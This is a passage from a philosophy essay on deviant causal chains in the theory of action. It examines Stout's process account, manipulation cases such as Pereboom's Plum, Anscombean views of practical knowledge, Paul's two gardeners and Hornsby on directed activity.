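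The thesis contains the beginnings of an explanation. In it, Stout rejects the most obvious proposal, that a process is a series of causally connected events and that an event belongs to the process if it is in the series. If a ball passes several points on a table, one after another, the whole series of passings does not explain the last one, because the last one is in the series. If the ball turned purple at the end, adding that change to the series would not make the change a result of the series either. But if the ball is rolling down an inclined groove, we can identify the process by the ball and the groove, without mentioning the ball's arrival at the last point, so it is informative to say that the ball arrived there as a result of the process. We can also identify the process before it is over, and it would have been the same process if someone had picked up the ball halfway. In Stout's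 *Processes*, this becomes the view that a process persists through time as a physical object does, while an event is spread out over time.

This lets us identify a process independently of its results, but not decide which of two processes a result belongs to. Stout's thesis discusses a piece of paper that catches fire when a flash of lightning and a lit match would each explain the fire, but only one of them lit the paper. We know what kind of evidence would settle which one did, since lightning and matches reach paper by different routes. It is less clear what would settle the question in Mele's last version of the climber case, where the climber has already begun to open his fingers on purpose when the feeling of their opening unnerves him. The mechanism for letting go has set off the mechanism of fear, and both run through the same nerves and muscles.

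John Hyman has also treated deviance as a general problem about potentialities. Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, reports Hyman's example of a man who takes a soporific drug before driving. The drug makes him so drowsy that he crashes, and the crash knocks him unconscious. The drug caused him to lose consciousness, but not in the way such drugs are supposed to. Hyman regards the deviant effects of desires as likewise side effects of a disposition rather than its manifestation. He thinks nobody can say in general how to draw this distinction, but that explanations of action can still be causal.

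Schroeder objects that we usually cannot tell which causal path a desire took. He bought a bicycle because he would like to go on cycling tours, but he might also have wanted to support the local bicycle shop and to look sporty to his neighbours. He argues that if the reason he acted for is the one that caused the purchase in the appropriate way, he cannot know which it was, and the concept is useless for assessing people's reasons. This is probably not a serious problem for Hyman, since a definition need not provide a test. It is a greater problem for Stout, who says in his thesis that an analysis should be an informative description of how to apply a concept. Stout can reply that we learn a good deal about the mechanism by finding out what someone would have done if, say, the cycling tours had been impossible. But that tells us which mechanisms the buyer embodies, and Schroeder could embody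 all three while his buying the bicycle belonged to the working of only one.

The word "characteristically" raises a different difficulty. Fear causes the driver, Al, to jerk the wheel by just the right amount whenever his car drifts. His fear characteristically results in what should happen for the car to stay on the road, so it seems that he stays on the road intentionally. Stout could reply that the fear does this only within narrow limits. If the steering jammed, Al should brake, but his fear would keep jerking his arms. However, we can change the example so that fear also makes him brake, sound the horn and shout to his passengers, each exactly when he should. Eventually it becomes reasonable to say that he is acting, and that fear is just how practical rationality operates in him. Stout does not say how many situations a mechanism has to deal with before its characteristic results are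 what should happen, and not merely certain movements that happen to be useful.

### Circularity and the dormitive virtue

Stout's general schema explains drying in terms of a drying mechanism, which looks circular. Stout accepts that the schema is not a reductive analysis, but denies that the circle is vicious, because we can specify the characteristic results of drying at least partly without using the notion of drying. For action, he goes further by replacing his initial phrase, "an intentionally-causing-things-to-be-G mechanism", with a description in terms of practical rationality that does not contain the word "intentionally". This frees the account of circularity only if we can understand practical rationality without already understanding action. He describes a version of practical rationality as a way of making recommendations for action, which suggests that we can't do so completely.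 But we can often work out what should happen for a letter to reach the postal system without first deciding whether anyone is posting it intentionally.

A related complaint is that such explanations are empty. In Molière's joke, a student explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, that is, a power to send people to sleep. Stout embraces the example, holding that opium put a patient to sleep if and only if the patient's falling asleep was part of the working of a dormitive potentiality that the opium embodied. He says this sounds like a tautology because it explains what it *means* for opium to put someone to sleep, not how opium does it. We then have to say what the characteristic results of such a potentiality are.

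This does not answer Schroeder's version of the complaint. Following Ryle, he argues that explaining behaviour by a disposition describes the behaviour as part of a pattern, and that a pattern is not a further cause. When a storm blows down a fence, saying that the fence was rotten adds something, because we can find that out independently, but saying that the fence was such that the storm would blow it down adds nothing. He thinks that philosophers make the same kind of empty remark when they explain a single polite act by a fleeting disposition to be polite.

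This is a good objection to treating the mechanism as a second cause alongside the request to pass the salt, but Stout does not need to treat it that way. For him, the mechanism connects the request with the passing, and attributing it to someone has consequences that we can check. If the salt cellar were out of reach, she would ask someone else to pass it, or stand up. We therefore learn more than that she passed the salt when her neighbour asked, so the explanation is not empty even if the mechanism operates only once.

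The solution to the problem of deviance also seems separable from the rest of Stout's theory. Stout thinks causal theorists could use the notion of a process to rule out deviant chains, but he objects to their starting with intentions. A causal theorist might say that someone does A intentionally if her A-ing belongs to the working of her intention to do A. The theorist would then have to explain what belongs to the working of an intention, but Stout owes a similar explanation. So even if the process model rules out deviant chains, that is not in itself a reason to give up the causal theory.

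### Throws and other ballistic actions

Stout says that the results of a process happen while the process is still happening. He counts it in favour of processes that they sustain their results, whereas the early links in a chain are over by the time the later ones occur. But when a man throws a ball of paper into a bin, he cannot affect where it goes once it has left his hand, and his throwing seems to be over before the paper lands. It would follow that getting the paper into the bin is not part of anything he was doing, and that nobody ever throws anything into a bin intentionally.

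Stout, in *Actions and Achievements*, calls such actions ballistic. The agent controls only the start of the process that produces the intended result. Stout agrees that the man gets the paper into the bin, but classifies this as a non-progressive achievement, meaning that although the man does it, there is no moment at which he *is doing* it. If he walked to the bin and put the paper in, he would be using a power to get paper into the bin, whereas in throwing it he uses a power to do something that is likely to get it there. Stout thinks that philosophers have wrongly treated ballistic actions as typical, and that actions the agent controls throughout are more fundamental.

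Stout applies the distinction to an example that Davidson used to challenge Elizabeth Anscombe's principle that a person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without observation. On her view, as *Ballistic Action* (2018) puts it, this knowledge is somehow part of the action and does not come after it. Davidson imagined someone pressing hard on a page in the hope of making ten legible carbon copies. In the passage that Shepherd and Carter (2022) quote, he says that the writer does not know whether he is succeeding, but that if he is producing ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. Other philosophers have replied that he is not producing the ten copies intentionally. Stout holds that the example does not count against Anscombe's principle if we take progressive action to be fundamental. Presumably he means that the writer is pressing hard and knows it, but is at no moment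 making the ten copies, though he may turn out to have made them.

This is a reasonable way to protect Anscombe's principle, but it is less helpful with deviance. If throwing paper into a bin is doing something likely to get it there, we need to know how the throw must lead to the landing. The paper might fly wide, hit a passing cat and drop into the bin, landing where the man wanted but by accident. Killing someone with a gun is also a ballistic action, so the gunman belongs to the class of agents that Stout regards as less fundamental. For that class, the account seems to need a link between an action and a later event, which the process model was supposed to avoid.

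Stout could extend the process instead. In his thesis, a mechanism's operating conditions may include parts of the world outside the machine or the person. Still air and a clear path to the bin might then be operating conditions of a paper-throwing mechanism. The paper's flight could be the last stage of that mechanism's working, much as rolling down the groove is the working of a ball and a slope. This would let ordinary throws and shots count as intentional and would exclude the case of the cat. But a process of acting could then continue after the agent had lost all control over it, so Stout would have to weaken his claim that control throughout the process is fundamental.

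The account has no such trouble with actions that are merely quick. A deliberate blink is awkward for theories that require feedback or guidance. Stout's formula requires only that the blink belong to the working of a mechanism that results in what should happen, even if nothing is corrected during the blink itself.

### Pancreases and thermostats

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is too cold, which is what should happen for the room to be warm. The formula applies only to agents, but Stout cannot use this to exclude thermostats, because he holds that being an agent is essentially being a teleological machine. He needs to show that a thermostat's mechanism is of the wrong kind.

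Stout's thesis starts with the pancreas, which releases more or less insulin as the level of sugar in the blood changes. Suppose a doctor is going to inject a strong glucose solution in a few minutes, and the only way to prevent a fatal rise in blood sugar is to release a large amount of insulin now. The pancreas will respond only after the injection, when it is too late. Any mechanism can fail, but Stout objects that no improvement in the pancreas's operating conditions would make it release insulin early. A diabetic person's operating conditions can be improved in this way. If it is apparent to her that she needs insulin now and her brain is working properly, she will take it. She may control her blood sugar much less reliably than a healthy pancreas would, but what she does depends on which means are best.

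Stout treats a programmed heating system in the same way. If someone leaves a window open beside one of its temperature sensors, it heats the wrong rooms. To make it do the right thing, we would have to change its program, which would make it a different mechanism. Stout rejects the reply that the system operates only when its programmed response is the best one, and so isn't really operating when the window is open. He compares it to a machine that repeats any whole number from 0 to 10 that one types in, except 2, when it does nothing. We can't describe this as a machine that repeats every number from 0 to 10 and add that it isn't operating when the number is 2. By the same reasoning, we can't describe the heating system as doing whatever is best and then exclude every situation in which it doesn't.

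A pancreas can still have a function. Stout distinguishes explaining why something is present from explaining what it does. Evolution may have given us pancreases because of what they do for us, just as someone gave hats brims to keep the rain off people's necks, but it doesn't follow that a pancreas releases insulin as a means to anything. The same distinction excludes pupil dilation, which Frankfurt called purposive but did not regard as action. The mechanism that widens the pupils would not switch on a lamp, even if that were the only way to see better.

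These replies rely on the thesis's strict standard for behaviour, which is objective practical rationality, or what really is the best means. That standard may exclude people as well. Suppose the only way for a chess player to win is a sequence of fifty exact moves that no human being could find. No improvement in her operating conditions would lead her to play them, unless we gave her a different mind, yet she is certainly trying to win. Stout says that the diabetic will do what is best when it is *apparent* to her that it is best. With that qualification, the chess player would count as trying to win, but it refers to how things seem to the agent, and Stout wants to explain beliefs and perceptions in terms of teleological activity, not the other way round.

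The 2007 formula is easier for people to satisfy, since it requires only what should happen according to some version of practical rationality, which may be flawed. The chess player satisfies it, and so does the man who throws salt over his shoulder. But the thermostat satisfies it too. One version of practical rationality has the fixed goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees and the fixed assumption that switching on the boiler is the only way to warm it, and the thermostat does whatever this version recommends. Stout's remaining defence is that a version of practical rationality must involve some sensitivity to the way things are and some reasoning about means. The thermostat differs greatly from the man with the salt cellar in these respects, but only in degree. It is sensitive to one thing and has one means, while he can deal with an empty cellar, a locked cupboard or a closed shop.

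## Whose process it is when another agent is involved

Stout's formula requires the agent to embody the mechanism that produces the result, and this condition matters when someone else contributes to the movement. In a 1993 case from Robert Audi, Tom intends to look at his watch to shorten a conversation. Ann can control his body by pressing buttons, and she enjoys the thought of making people do what they would have done anyway. She presses the buttons, and Tom looks at his watch exactly when and how he intended. He notices nothing, but Stout says he does not look at his watch intentionally.

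In Peacocke's similar case, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and stimulates her nerves to produce the movement she intends. Peacocke denies that the movement is her action, because he thinks an agent must originate her own actions. Bishop calls a causal path "heteromesial" when it runs from one agent's intention to the matching behaviour through a second agent's actions.

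### Why sensitivity does not settle the matter

If Ann had pressed her buttons at that moment by coincidence, Tom's intention would have caused nothing, and even the simplest causal theory could deny that he looked intentionally. The case is harder if she monitors his brain and presses whichever buttons match what he intends. His movements then pass the test that the climber fails, because if he had intended to scratch his ear instead, Ann would have sent his hand to his ear. The neurophysiologist could likewise match the movements of the man at the table to however far he intended to reach, and might even be more accurate than healthy nerves. Repeatability doesn't help either, because if a neurophysiologist attended the same patient every day, her intervention would become the normal way for the patient's intentions to succeed.

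Peacocke's own solution was to require that the causal chain not run through another person's intentions. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that this is arbitrary. The requirement also seems to exclude genuine actions. In an example of Bishop's, an assistant holds the wires that connect a patient's nerves, doing what an undamaged nerve would do. The patient can move her arm only because he intentionally keeps hold of the wires. The causal chain therefore runs through his action, yet she surely moves her arm herself.

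Bishop's feedback clause distinguishes the two cases. While the assistant holds the wires, information about how the arm is moving still returns to the patient, who can correct the movement. In Peacocke's case it returns to the neurophysiologist, if to anyone. But *Agential Systems* points out that the neurophysiologist could pass this information to the patient, just as he passes her intentions to her muscles. Both would then receive it, so the clause would no longer distinguish the cases.

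This enlarged case may no longer be deviant. A patient who feels her arm drifting, intends to correct it and gets the correction she intends has most of what the assistant's patient has. A blink is a clearer problem for Bishop because it is too quick for his clause to apply. If the neurophysiologist makes someone blink just as she intends to, the blink counts as her action on his account.

### Stout's answer

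Stout accepts that agency is at work in Tom's case, but the problem is whose agency it is. Ann has an aim, and pressing the buttons is what she should do to get Tom to look at his watch. The movement is therefore part of the operation of the right kind of mechanism, but that mechanism is Ann's. Stout compares this with the washing in the tumble dryer, where the drying mechanism did not belong to the wind.

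Stout admits that he leaves the phrase "embodies the potentiality" unexplained, and calls this "a challenge rather than an objection". The most obvious explanation, that an agent embodies whatever goes on in her body, fails. Tom's body is part of Ann's mechanism, as Stout acknowledges, and hiding her apparatus inside his skull would not make it any more his. Conversely, an artificial hand can be its wearer's own even though it was made in a factory.

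A variation on the case suggests that Ann's power over Tom isn't the deciding factor either. Following Frankfurt's 1969 argument, Stout supposes that if Tom is not about to decide to look at his watch, Ann will press the levers in his brain to make him decide to. But Tom decides for himself, and she does nothing. Frankfurt would hold him responsible for looking, although in some sense he could not have done otherwise. Tom also looks intentionally, because Ann plays no part in the process that actually turns his eyes to the watch.

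### Making a mechanism one's own

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility has the same two parts. A person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that mechanism is her own.

She need not respond to every reason. In one of Mele's examples, agoraphobia keeps Fred at home on the day of his daughter's wedding, though he would have left if the house had been on fire. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) hold that Fred is responsible for staying at home, which does not mean he is to blame. They contrast him with someone who is "like a marionette" because another person directly manipulates their brain.

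On their view, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, describes this as a gradual result of moral education. A child comes to believe that her choices and movements affect her surroundings, and that they make her a fair target for moral reactions such as resentment. In acquiring these beliefs, she makes certain mechanisms her own. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book, insist that this must actually have happened in the person's past. Tom has presumably taken responsibility for his ordinary practical reasoning, but not for Ann's buttons, which he has never heard of.

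This condition is too demanding to explain what Stout means by "embodies". Mele imagines Phil, who has become convinced that nobody is ever morally responsible. Fischer and Ravizza reply that Phil is not a fit target for attitudes like resentment, since he does not see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. Even if they are right, Phil can still look at his watch on purpose. So can a child too young to have beliefs about resentment, and a spider can walk across a table without any such beliefs.

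The requirement about the past raises a similar problem. Bratman imagines a neurosurgeon operating on him without his knowledge or consent to give him new desires that fit together and still respond to reasons. He thinks she has done wrong but may still have produced a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza, however, think responsibility depends on history. Bratman's view is more convincing, at least for intentional action. If the patient's new desires lead him to buy a piano, and he tries a second shop because the first is closed, he buys it intentionally, wherever the desires came from.

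Stout objects that Fischer and Ravizza introduce the mechanism only to explain what makes ordinary agency responsible, when ordinary agency already requires it. If he is right, we need a notion of ownership that applies to Phil and the spider too.

### Manipulation and the identity of a process

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, applies second-agent deviance to a debate about free will. Compatibilists believe that people can be free and responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do. Derk Pereboom argues against them with four versions of a story in which Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons:

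1. Just before Plum deliberates, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning selfish enough to ensure that he decides to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not intervene now.
3. Plum's home and community trained him to reason in this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events determine every decision.

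In each version, Plum meets the conditions for responsibility that various compatibilists have proposed, including responsiveness to reasons. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the next could make him responsible. He therefore concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth version either, although nobody has manipulated him there.

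Fischer replies that Plum is not responsible in the first version, because the mechanism is not his own, but can be responsible in the second. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom concedes that he had neglected this part of Fischer's theory.

Buckareff goes further and denies that Plum makes a decision in the first version. He holds that the objects and powers active in a causal process determine its type, so adding a new power changes the type. For example, giving a poisoned man an antidote turns a poisoning into a failed attempt at poisoning. On Buckareff's account, an exercise of intentional agency must begin with an intention that the agent forms in response to reasons, and the agent must then guide the process until she has carried out that intention. Plum meets the first condition because he intends to make up his mind about killing White, but he fails the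 second because the neuroscientists guide his deliberation to the outcome they want. In the fourth version nobody else guides his deliberation, so Plum does decide, and Pereboom cannot treat the two versions alike.

The identity of the process plays a smaller role in this argument than it first appears to. Buckareff accepts that a device implanted to replace damaged pathways in Plum's brain would enable him to make decisions, even though the device also introduces new powers. He rules out the neuroscientists because their powers are "alien". They belong to other agents, who are pursuing their own goal and not cooperating with Plum. We therefore have to know whose powers are at work, and for whose ends, before we can say that the process is of the wrong type.

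Plum's situation also differs from that of Peacocke's patient because the neuroscientists want him to decide on murder, whereas he intends only to make up his mind. Buckareff replies that the two intentions need not match for the path to be deviant. If Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, and Mary intervenes in Maria's brain to ensure that Maria gives to some famine charity or other, it is still deviant. That seems right, but the timing also differs. The neurophysiologist acts after the patient has formed her intention, and produces the movement himself. Pereboom's neuroscientists press their button before Plum starts to deliberate, and Plum then weighs his reasons. In Buckareff's retelling, they intervene as Plum begins deciding, which makes the case more like Peacocke's.

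Pereboom compares the effect of the button to that of bad news. Hearing that the home team has lost can make a person more selfish for a while, but he can still make decisions. Buckareff answers that nobody is steering the disappointed fan towards a particular outcome. But suppose an enemy of White's tells Plum the score, knowing that it will lead him to murder her. Plum surely still decides to kill her, so the decision does not become someone else's just because a second agent is involved who intends the outcome and can foresee it.

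Even if Buckareff is right about the first version, Pereboom could start his argument from the second. Buckareff admits this, but thinks the argument gets its intuitive force from the first.

### Prostheses, helpers and vetoes

We can vary the helper to look for the feature that determines whose process it is. Suppose a woman has lost the use of her arm and intends to pick up a cup.

| What connects her intention with the movement | What happens if she intends something the helper would not choose |
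|---|---|
| A prosthetic arm picks up signals from her nerves and moves to match | There is no helper, and the arm does what she intends |
| A faithful helper reads her intentions and stimulates the matching nerves, whatever he wants himself | Her arm does what she intends |
| A helper with a veto does the same, but leaves the nerves alone when he objects | Her arm stays still |
| A helper like Ann matches her intentions only while it suits him | Her arm does what he prefers |

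The woman with the prosthetic arm picks up the cup herself, because the arm has no aims of its own and does the job of the limb it replaced.

The faithful helper is more controversial. Buckareff says that if the neuroscientists had pledged always to serve Plum's goals, whatever their own, they would be like a prosthesis, and would share responsibility with him. But he also quotes Bishop's remark that it is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist" how the patient's body moves, even if he adopts a policy of matching her intentions. The helper could abandon his policy at any time, but the assistant could also let go of the wires at any time, and we don't conclude that he is moving the patient's arm. As long as the helper keeps his pledge, the woman's arm does what her purposes require. If she notices that the cup is hot and decides to take it by the handle, her fingers go to the handle. It seems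 reasonable to say that she picks up the cup and he helps. It is less clear that moving her arm is a basic action of hers, since her arm moves only because he does something else in order to move it.

With a veto, the helper can also prevent her from acting, but that alone does not change the verdict. When he doesn't use it, she picks up the cup because she intended to and in the way she intended. Similarly, a museum guard who could have stopped a visitor at the door has not walked in on the visitor's behalf.

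Buckareff might disagree, because he counts a case as deviant if a surgeon secretly implants a device that carries out a person's intentions only when those intentions match the surgeon's own. He thinks that the device, though not an agent, acts for the surgeon by proxy. The disagreement may be partly a matter of degree. If the helper blocks one movement in a thousand, to stop the woman from hurting herself, his consent is little more than a condition for her arm to work. If he allows only the one in a thousand that advances a plan of his own, he is using her intentions to trigger what he wants done.

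The verdict clearly changes for the helper who resembles Ann. He selects the movement for his own ends, so if those diverge from the woman's, her arm moves to serve his. The faithful helper also selects movements, but only to serve the woman's ends. In Frankfurt's version of the case, Ann has ends of her own but selects nothing, because Tom decides without her. This suggests that an agent embodies a mechanism when it works to achieve her ends and no one else is using it to achieve theirs instead.

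On this suggestion, it doesn't matter where an agent's ends came from. If the neuroscientists press their button once and then leave Plum alone, his reasoning serves his own ends, which are now more selfish. He would abandon the murder if he learned that White's death would ruin him. The decision to kill her is therefore his, though this doesn't settle whether he is responsible. If they instead keep adjusting his reasoning until it arrives at murder, they are doing what Ann does, and Buckareff is right that the decision is not Plum's.

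## Accounts that do not separate the intention from the action

Causal theorists start with an intention and a movement and look for the right link between them. Some philosophers think this starting point creates the problem of deviant causal chains, because two things that can exist separately can always match by accident. They therefore refuse to analyze action as an intention plus a separate movement. Davidson did not reject that analysis, but he gave a reason to doubt that anyone would find the right link.

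### What deviant chains deviate from

Davidson's reason was that a full list of the right conditions would amount to a strict psychological law, and he believed there were no such laws. Such a law would not need to mention causes. Davidson wrote, in a passage Keil quotes, that "unavoidable mention of causality is a cloak for ignorance", meaning that we mention causes when we lack exact laws. Fully repairing the causal theory would therefore make its appeal to causes unnecessary.

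Keil accepts Davidson's conclusion but thinks it doesn't explain what deviant chains deviate from, even though we recognise them when we meet them. They don't deviate from the way nature works. Keil compares them to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effects only in that nobody wanted them. No physical property distinguishes deviant chains from other chains. Strictly speaking, they don't deviate from the agent's plan either, because the gunman's plan included nothing about pigs.

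According to Keil, deviant causal chains deviate from what would have happened if events had matched the agent's intention as he can spell it out *afterwards*. When the gunman fired, he could only assume that things would go normally. Now that he knows about the pigs, he can say that he didn't mean to do it like that. He is adding a detail to his intention that he couldn't have added before, not withdrawing it, since he did want the man dead. Keil thinks this is a problem for causal theorists, because they can appeal only to attitudes that the agent had in time to cause the movement.

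The gunman could say whatever suits him, so Keil borrows a test from Christoph Lumer, which is whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication. In an example of Carl Ginet's, a footballer shoots at goal and the goalkeeper touches the ball, which changes course slightly and still goes in. The footballer would have taken the same shot anyway, so he scored intentionally. Keil adds that the agent's state of mind when he acted already fixed what he would have answered if asked.

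This addition helps causal theorists somewhat, because if the agent's state of mind at the time fixed the answer, they can refer to that state too. The test also misclassifies some cases. If the gunman had known that he would miss but that the pigs would trample his victim, he would probably have fired anyway, and by Lumer's test he would then have killed the man intentionally. Keil replies to a similar objection that a complication the agent had considered would not have produced a deviant chain. That is true of a gunman who knew about the pigs, but the test is meant to classify the one who didn't. Similarly, Fred would still have filled in *b* if he had known that his slip of the pencil had landed on the correct answer. The test is also hard to apply to the climber, because he didn't go ahead with anything.

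Torbjörn Tännsjö claims in *On deviant causal chains* (2009) that we don't need a general criterion. Whether he is right depends on what we want from a causal theory. Davidson's modest claim that action involves no mysterious acts of will can be true even if nobody finds a criterion, but a reductive definition has to cover cases that nobody has judged yet. Schlosser replies in *Bending it Like Beckham* that the most difficult cases of deviance share a structure. If they do, we would expect to be able to say something general about what goes wrong in them.

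### Practical knowledge as a formal cause

Philosophers influenced by Anscombe give a more radical response. Paul explains it with Aristotle's distinction between efficient and formal causes. An efficient cause brings a change about, as a carpenter brings a table into existence. A formal cause makes something the kind of thing it is, as the arrangement of the wood makes it a table and not a pile of planks. On this view, thought is the formal cause of action, and the causal theory mistakes it for the efficient cause. Paul acknowledges that Anscombe never described her theory in these terms, but they fit how others have developed it.

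The view begins with the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions. A woman making an omelette knows what she is making without observing herself, while someone watching has to work it out from her movements. If we ask why she is breaking eggs, she says she is making an omelette, and if we ask why she is doing that, she says it is for lunch. Her answers reveal an order of means and ends in her thinking. According to Anscombe's followers, this order unites breaking the eggs, beating them and heating the pan into a single action. The onlooker's knowledge has to fit what happens, but the woman's knowledge also helps make what happens the making of an omelette. To describe this, Anscombe borrowed Aquinas's phrase that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands".

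If this is right, nothing could have the form of an intentional action and come about by accident. Paul illustrates the point with a case of Mele's. A philosopher intends to knock over his glass of water to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass to the floor. He doesn't know without observation that he is knocking it over, and he doesn't think of the movement as a step in distracting anyone. So nothing makes the spasm, the fall of the glass and the commentator's distraction one action. An Anscombean can treat the climber in the same way, since the climber has to notice that his hold is loosening.

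A harder case is someone who thinks he is acting but isn't. Chen's John intends to kneel and propose, and cramps lower him onto one knee so smoothly that he notices nothing wrong. If we asked him why he was kneeling, he would say at once, without having to look at his legs, that he was proposing, and his answer has the right order of means and ends. An Anscombean has to reply that John's thought is not knowledge, because it doesn't make his descent the movement it is. That is probably right, but we seem to know it only because we have already judged that the cramps brought him down.

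As Paul states the view, the agent's thought amounts to knowledge of what she is doing unless its execution misfires completely. John's execution did misfire, although his knee ended up where he wanted it. If nobody can say what a misfire is without relying on the notion of intentional action, then "unless it misfires" is no more informative than "in the right way".

Paul also objects that a formal cause does not explain how the body comes to move. Even if John's thought would ordinarily make a movement of his leg a kneeling, an efficient cause still has to bend the leg. An Anscombean can hardly deny this, but once she adds an efficient cause to her account, she has to say how it is related to the agent's thought, and the cramps could intervene between the two.

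### Why success is no accident

David Horst addresses the same difficulty. When a person acts intentionally, it is no accident that she does what she intends to do, and Horst argues that the causal theory is poorly suited to explain why.

Paul's description of the causal theory helps show the problem. An intention to build a squirrel house represents the building of a squirrel house, but so do a wish to build one and an idle daydream about it. The intention differs from these in its power to start the building and guide it. The theory therefore contains two separable elements, a representation and a causal power. When a climber's intention to let go makes his hands open, the intention both causes the opening and represents it, but these are separate facts. Both hold whether he lets go on purpose or nervousness loosens his grip.

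Horst proposes instead that an intention is a special kind of cause, one that *essentially* represents its effect. A stone, by contrast, breaks a window without representing the breaking. On Horst's view, we cannot first describe how an intention causes something and then check separately whether the effect matches the intention.

Causal theorists can answer that the match between intention and movement is no coincidence when the movement meets Peacocke's sensitivity condition. The man whose nervous jerks grow in proportion to his intended reach shows that meeting this condition may not be enough for intentional action, but even in his case the intention and the movement are connected.

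To apply Horst's proposal, we also need to know when an intention is operating as the special kind of cause. The climber's intention to loosen his hold has the unintended effect of making him nervous, and his nervousness loosens his hold. So an intention can cause the intended result in the way a loud noise might, without its content guiding the result. If the test for the special kind of cause is whether the agent is acting intentionally, Horst may have described intentional action correctly, but we cannot use his description to decide whether the climber acted.

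### Paul's two gardeners

The complaint so far has been that formal causation relies on a judgement about deviance. Paul thinks it also produces a deviance of its own, and adapts an example of Anscombe's to show this. Two gardeners are pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house, moving their arms in exactly the same way. A reliable source has told both that the water is poisoned, and both know that the people in the house, a gang of evil politicians, will drink it. One, whom Paul calls Murderous Gardener, wants to kill them so that another party can take power. The other, Indifferent Gardener, doesn't care what happens to them and just wants to earn his pay.

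It seems clear that only Murderous Gardener intends to poison the politicians. Indifferent Gardener foresees the poisoning as a side effect. But suppose an action takes its form from what the agent knows, without observation, that he is doing. Each man knows without observation that in moving his arm he is working the pump, that in working the pump he is filling the cistern, and that in filling the cistern he is poisoning the people in the house. Their actions should then have the same form, which would mean that Indifferent Gardener is also poisoning the politicians intentionally.

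Paul calls this "deviant formal causation" and admits to taking some liberty with the terms. It is not much like the climber's case, since nothing happens by accident in either garden. But both problems involve a mismatch, because an ordinary deviant chain makes an accident look like an action and the theory here makes a side effect look like an aim.

Anscombe would point out that the gardeners give different answers when we ask why they are poisoning the politicians. Paul replies that being ready to give one answer rather than another can't by itself change what someone has done. People often disown things they fully intended, so something other than the answer must make an action intentional.

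Perhaps the difference lies in how they reasoned. Murderous Gardener reasoned from pumping to filling the cistern, then to the poisoning, then to the change of government. Indifferent Gardener reasoned from pumping to filling the cistern to getting paid, and worked out separately that people would die. Paul answers that Indifferent Gardener knew about the poison when he decided to pump, and that we have no good reason to exclude this knowledge from his practical reasoning unless we already assume that the poisoning was a side effect. Indifferent Gardener could even say that he is poisoning the politicians to earn his pay, because he has to fill the cistern and there is no other water.

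I find this reply too quick, or at least the last part of it.

The poison is not a step towards his pay, and he would have earned the same with clean water. Still, this defence relies on what would have happened in other circumstances, as Paul's own solution does.

Paul considers two other replies open to the Anscombean. One is to accept, with Henry Sidgwick, that people intend everything they foresee. Anscombe thought this "obviously incorrect". Paul is more sympathetic, since Indifferent Gardener did choose his action together with its foreseen effects, but she keeps the distinction because we rely on it when we blame people. The other reply is to use the agent's desires to distinguish his aims from side effects. Against this, she uses Jonathan Bennett's argument about a bomber who kills civilians to terrify the enemy. Strictly, his desire requires only that the civilians *appear* dead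 until the war is over, so their actual deaths would count as a side effect. Desires can also include too much, since a gardener who would secretly enjoy the deaths might still be aiming only to do his job.

Paul concludes that an intention is a commitment to bringing something about, not a kind of belief. If the politicians switched to bottled water, Murderous Gardener would look for another way to poison them, while Indifferent Gardener would do nothing. But if the pump broke, Indifferent Gardener would try to fill the cistern some other way, because his pay depends on it. Paul thinks that the men's commitments cause and explain these differences, and that this gives the causal theory an advantage over Anscombe's.

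The bottled water does distinguish the gardeners, but it does not obviously favour the causal theory. Stout could say that Murderous Gardener embodies a mechanism that results in what should happen for the politicians to be poisoned, and that Indifferent Gardener embodies one that results in what should happen for him to be paid. This describes the same difference without starting from a commitment. A commitment also does not rule out ordinary deviance. If Murderous Gardener's commitment made his arm tremble on the handle until the pump began to work, he would have the right aim but would not be pumping intentionally. Paul does not claim that a commitment rules out such cases, and says that no solution to the problem of deviance is generally accepted.

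An Anscombean might insist that Murderous Gardener, unlike the other man, knows that he is pumping *in order to* poison the politicians. Paul would ask what makes this true. That is a fair question for someone who offers a reductive analysis, but it has less force against someone who thinks that "in order to" is as basic as anything we could use to explain it. Such a person, however, has also given up on explaining why the climber's case is different.

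### Crossing the street and having crossed it

Other critics of the causal theory object to its treatment of actions as events. Hornsby's *Actions and Activity* (2012) starts from a dilemma about a woman who raises her arm. If causation always links one event to another, her raising her arm is either the same event as her arm's going up or the cause of that event. If they are the same event, one can't cause the other, though "raise" seems to mean roughly "cause to go up". If her raising her arm is the cause, it presumably comes first and happens somewhere inside her, so nobody ever sees anyone raise an arm.

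Hornsby escapes the dilemma by denying that the causing links two events. The woman is causing her arm to move upwards for as long as she is raising it. There is only one event, and the causing is internal to the activity that makes up that event.

Hornsby distinguishes activity, such as strolling, from particular events, such as a stroll. Davidson held that if Sebastian strolled through Bologna at 2 a.m., then an event, a stroll, was going on then. Hornsby points out that "Sebastian is strolling" was already true at 2 a.m., no matter when he had set out or how long he would keep going. She compares strolling with beer. We can say that there was strolling at 2 a.m. without picking out a stroll, just as we can say that there is beer in the fridge without counting bottles. A stroll consists of strolling in much the way that a bottleful of beer consists of beer.

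The difference is clearer with actions that have a natural end. "She is crossing the street" can be true even if a friend calls the woman back before she reaches the other side, whereas "She crossed the street" is true only if she got there. Like the man whose omelette was interrupted, she is already doing something intentionally while she is still in the road, although there is no completed event for her intention to have caused. Hornsby calls this directed activity, meaning activity in progress toward a certain outcome, whether or not that outcome occurs.

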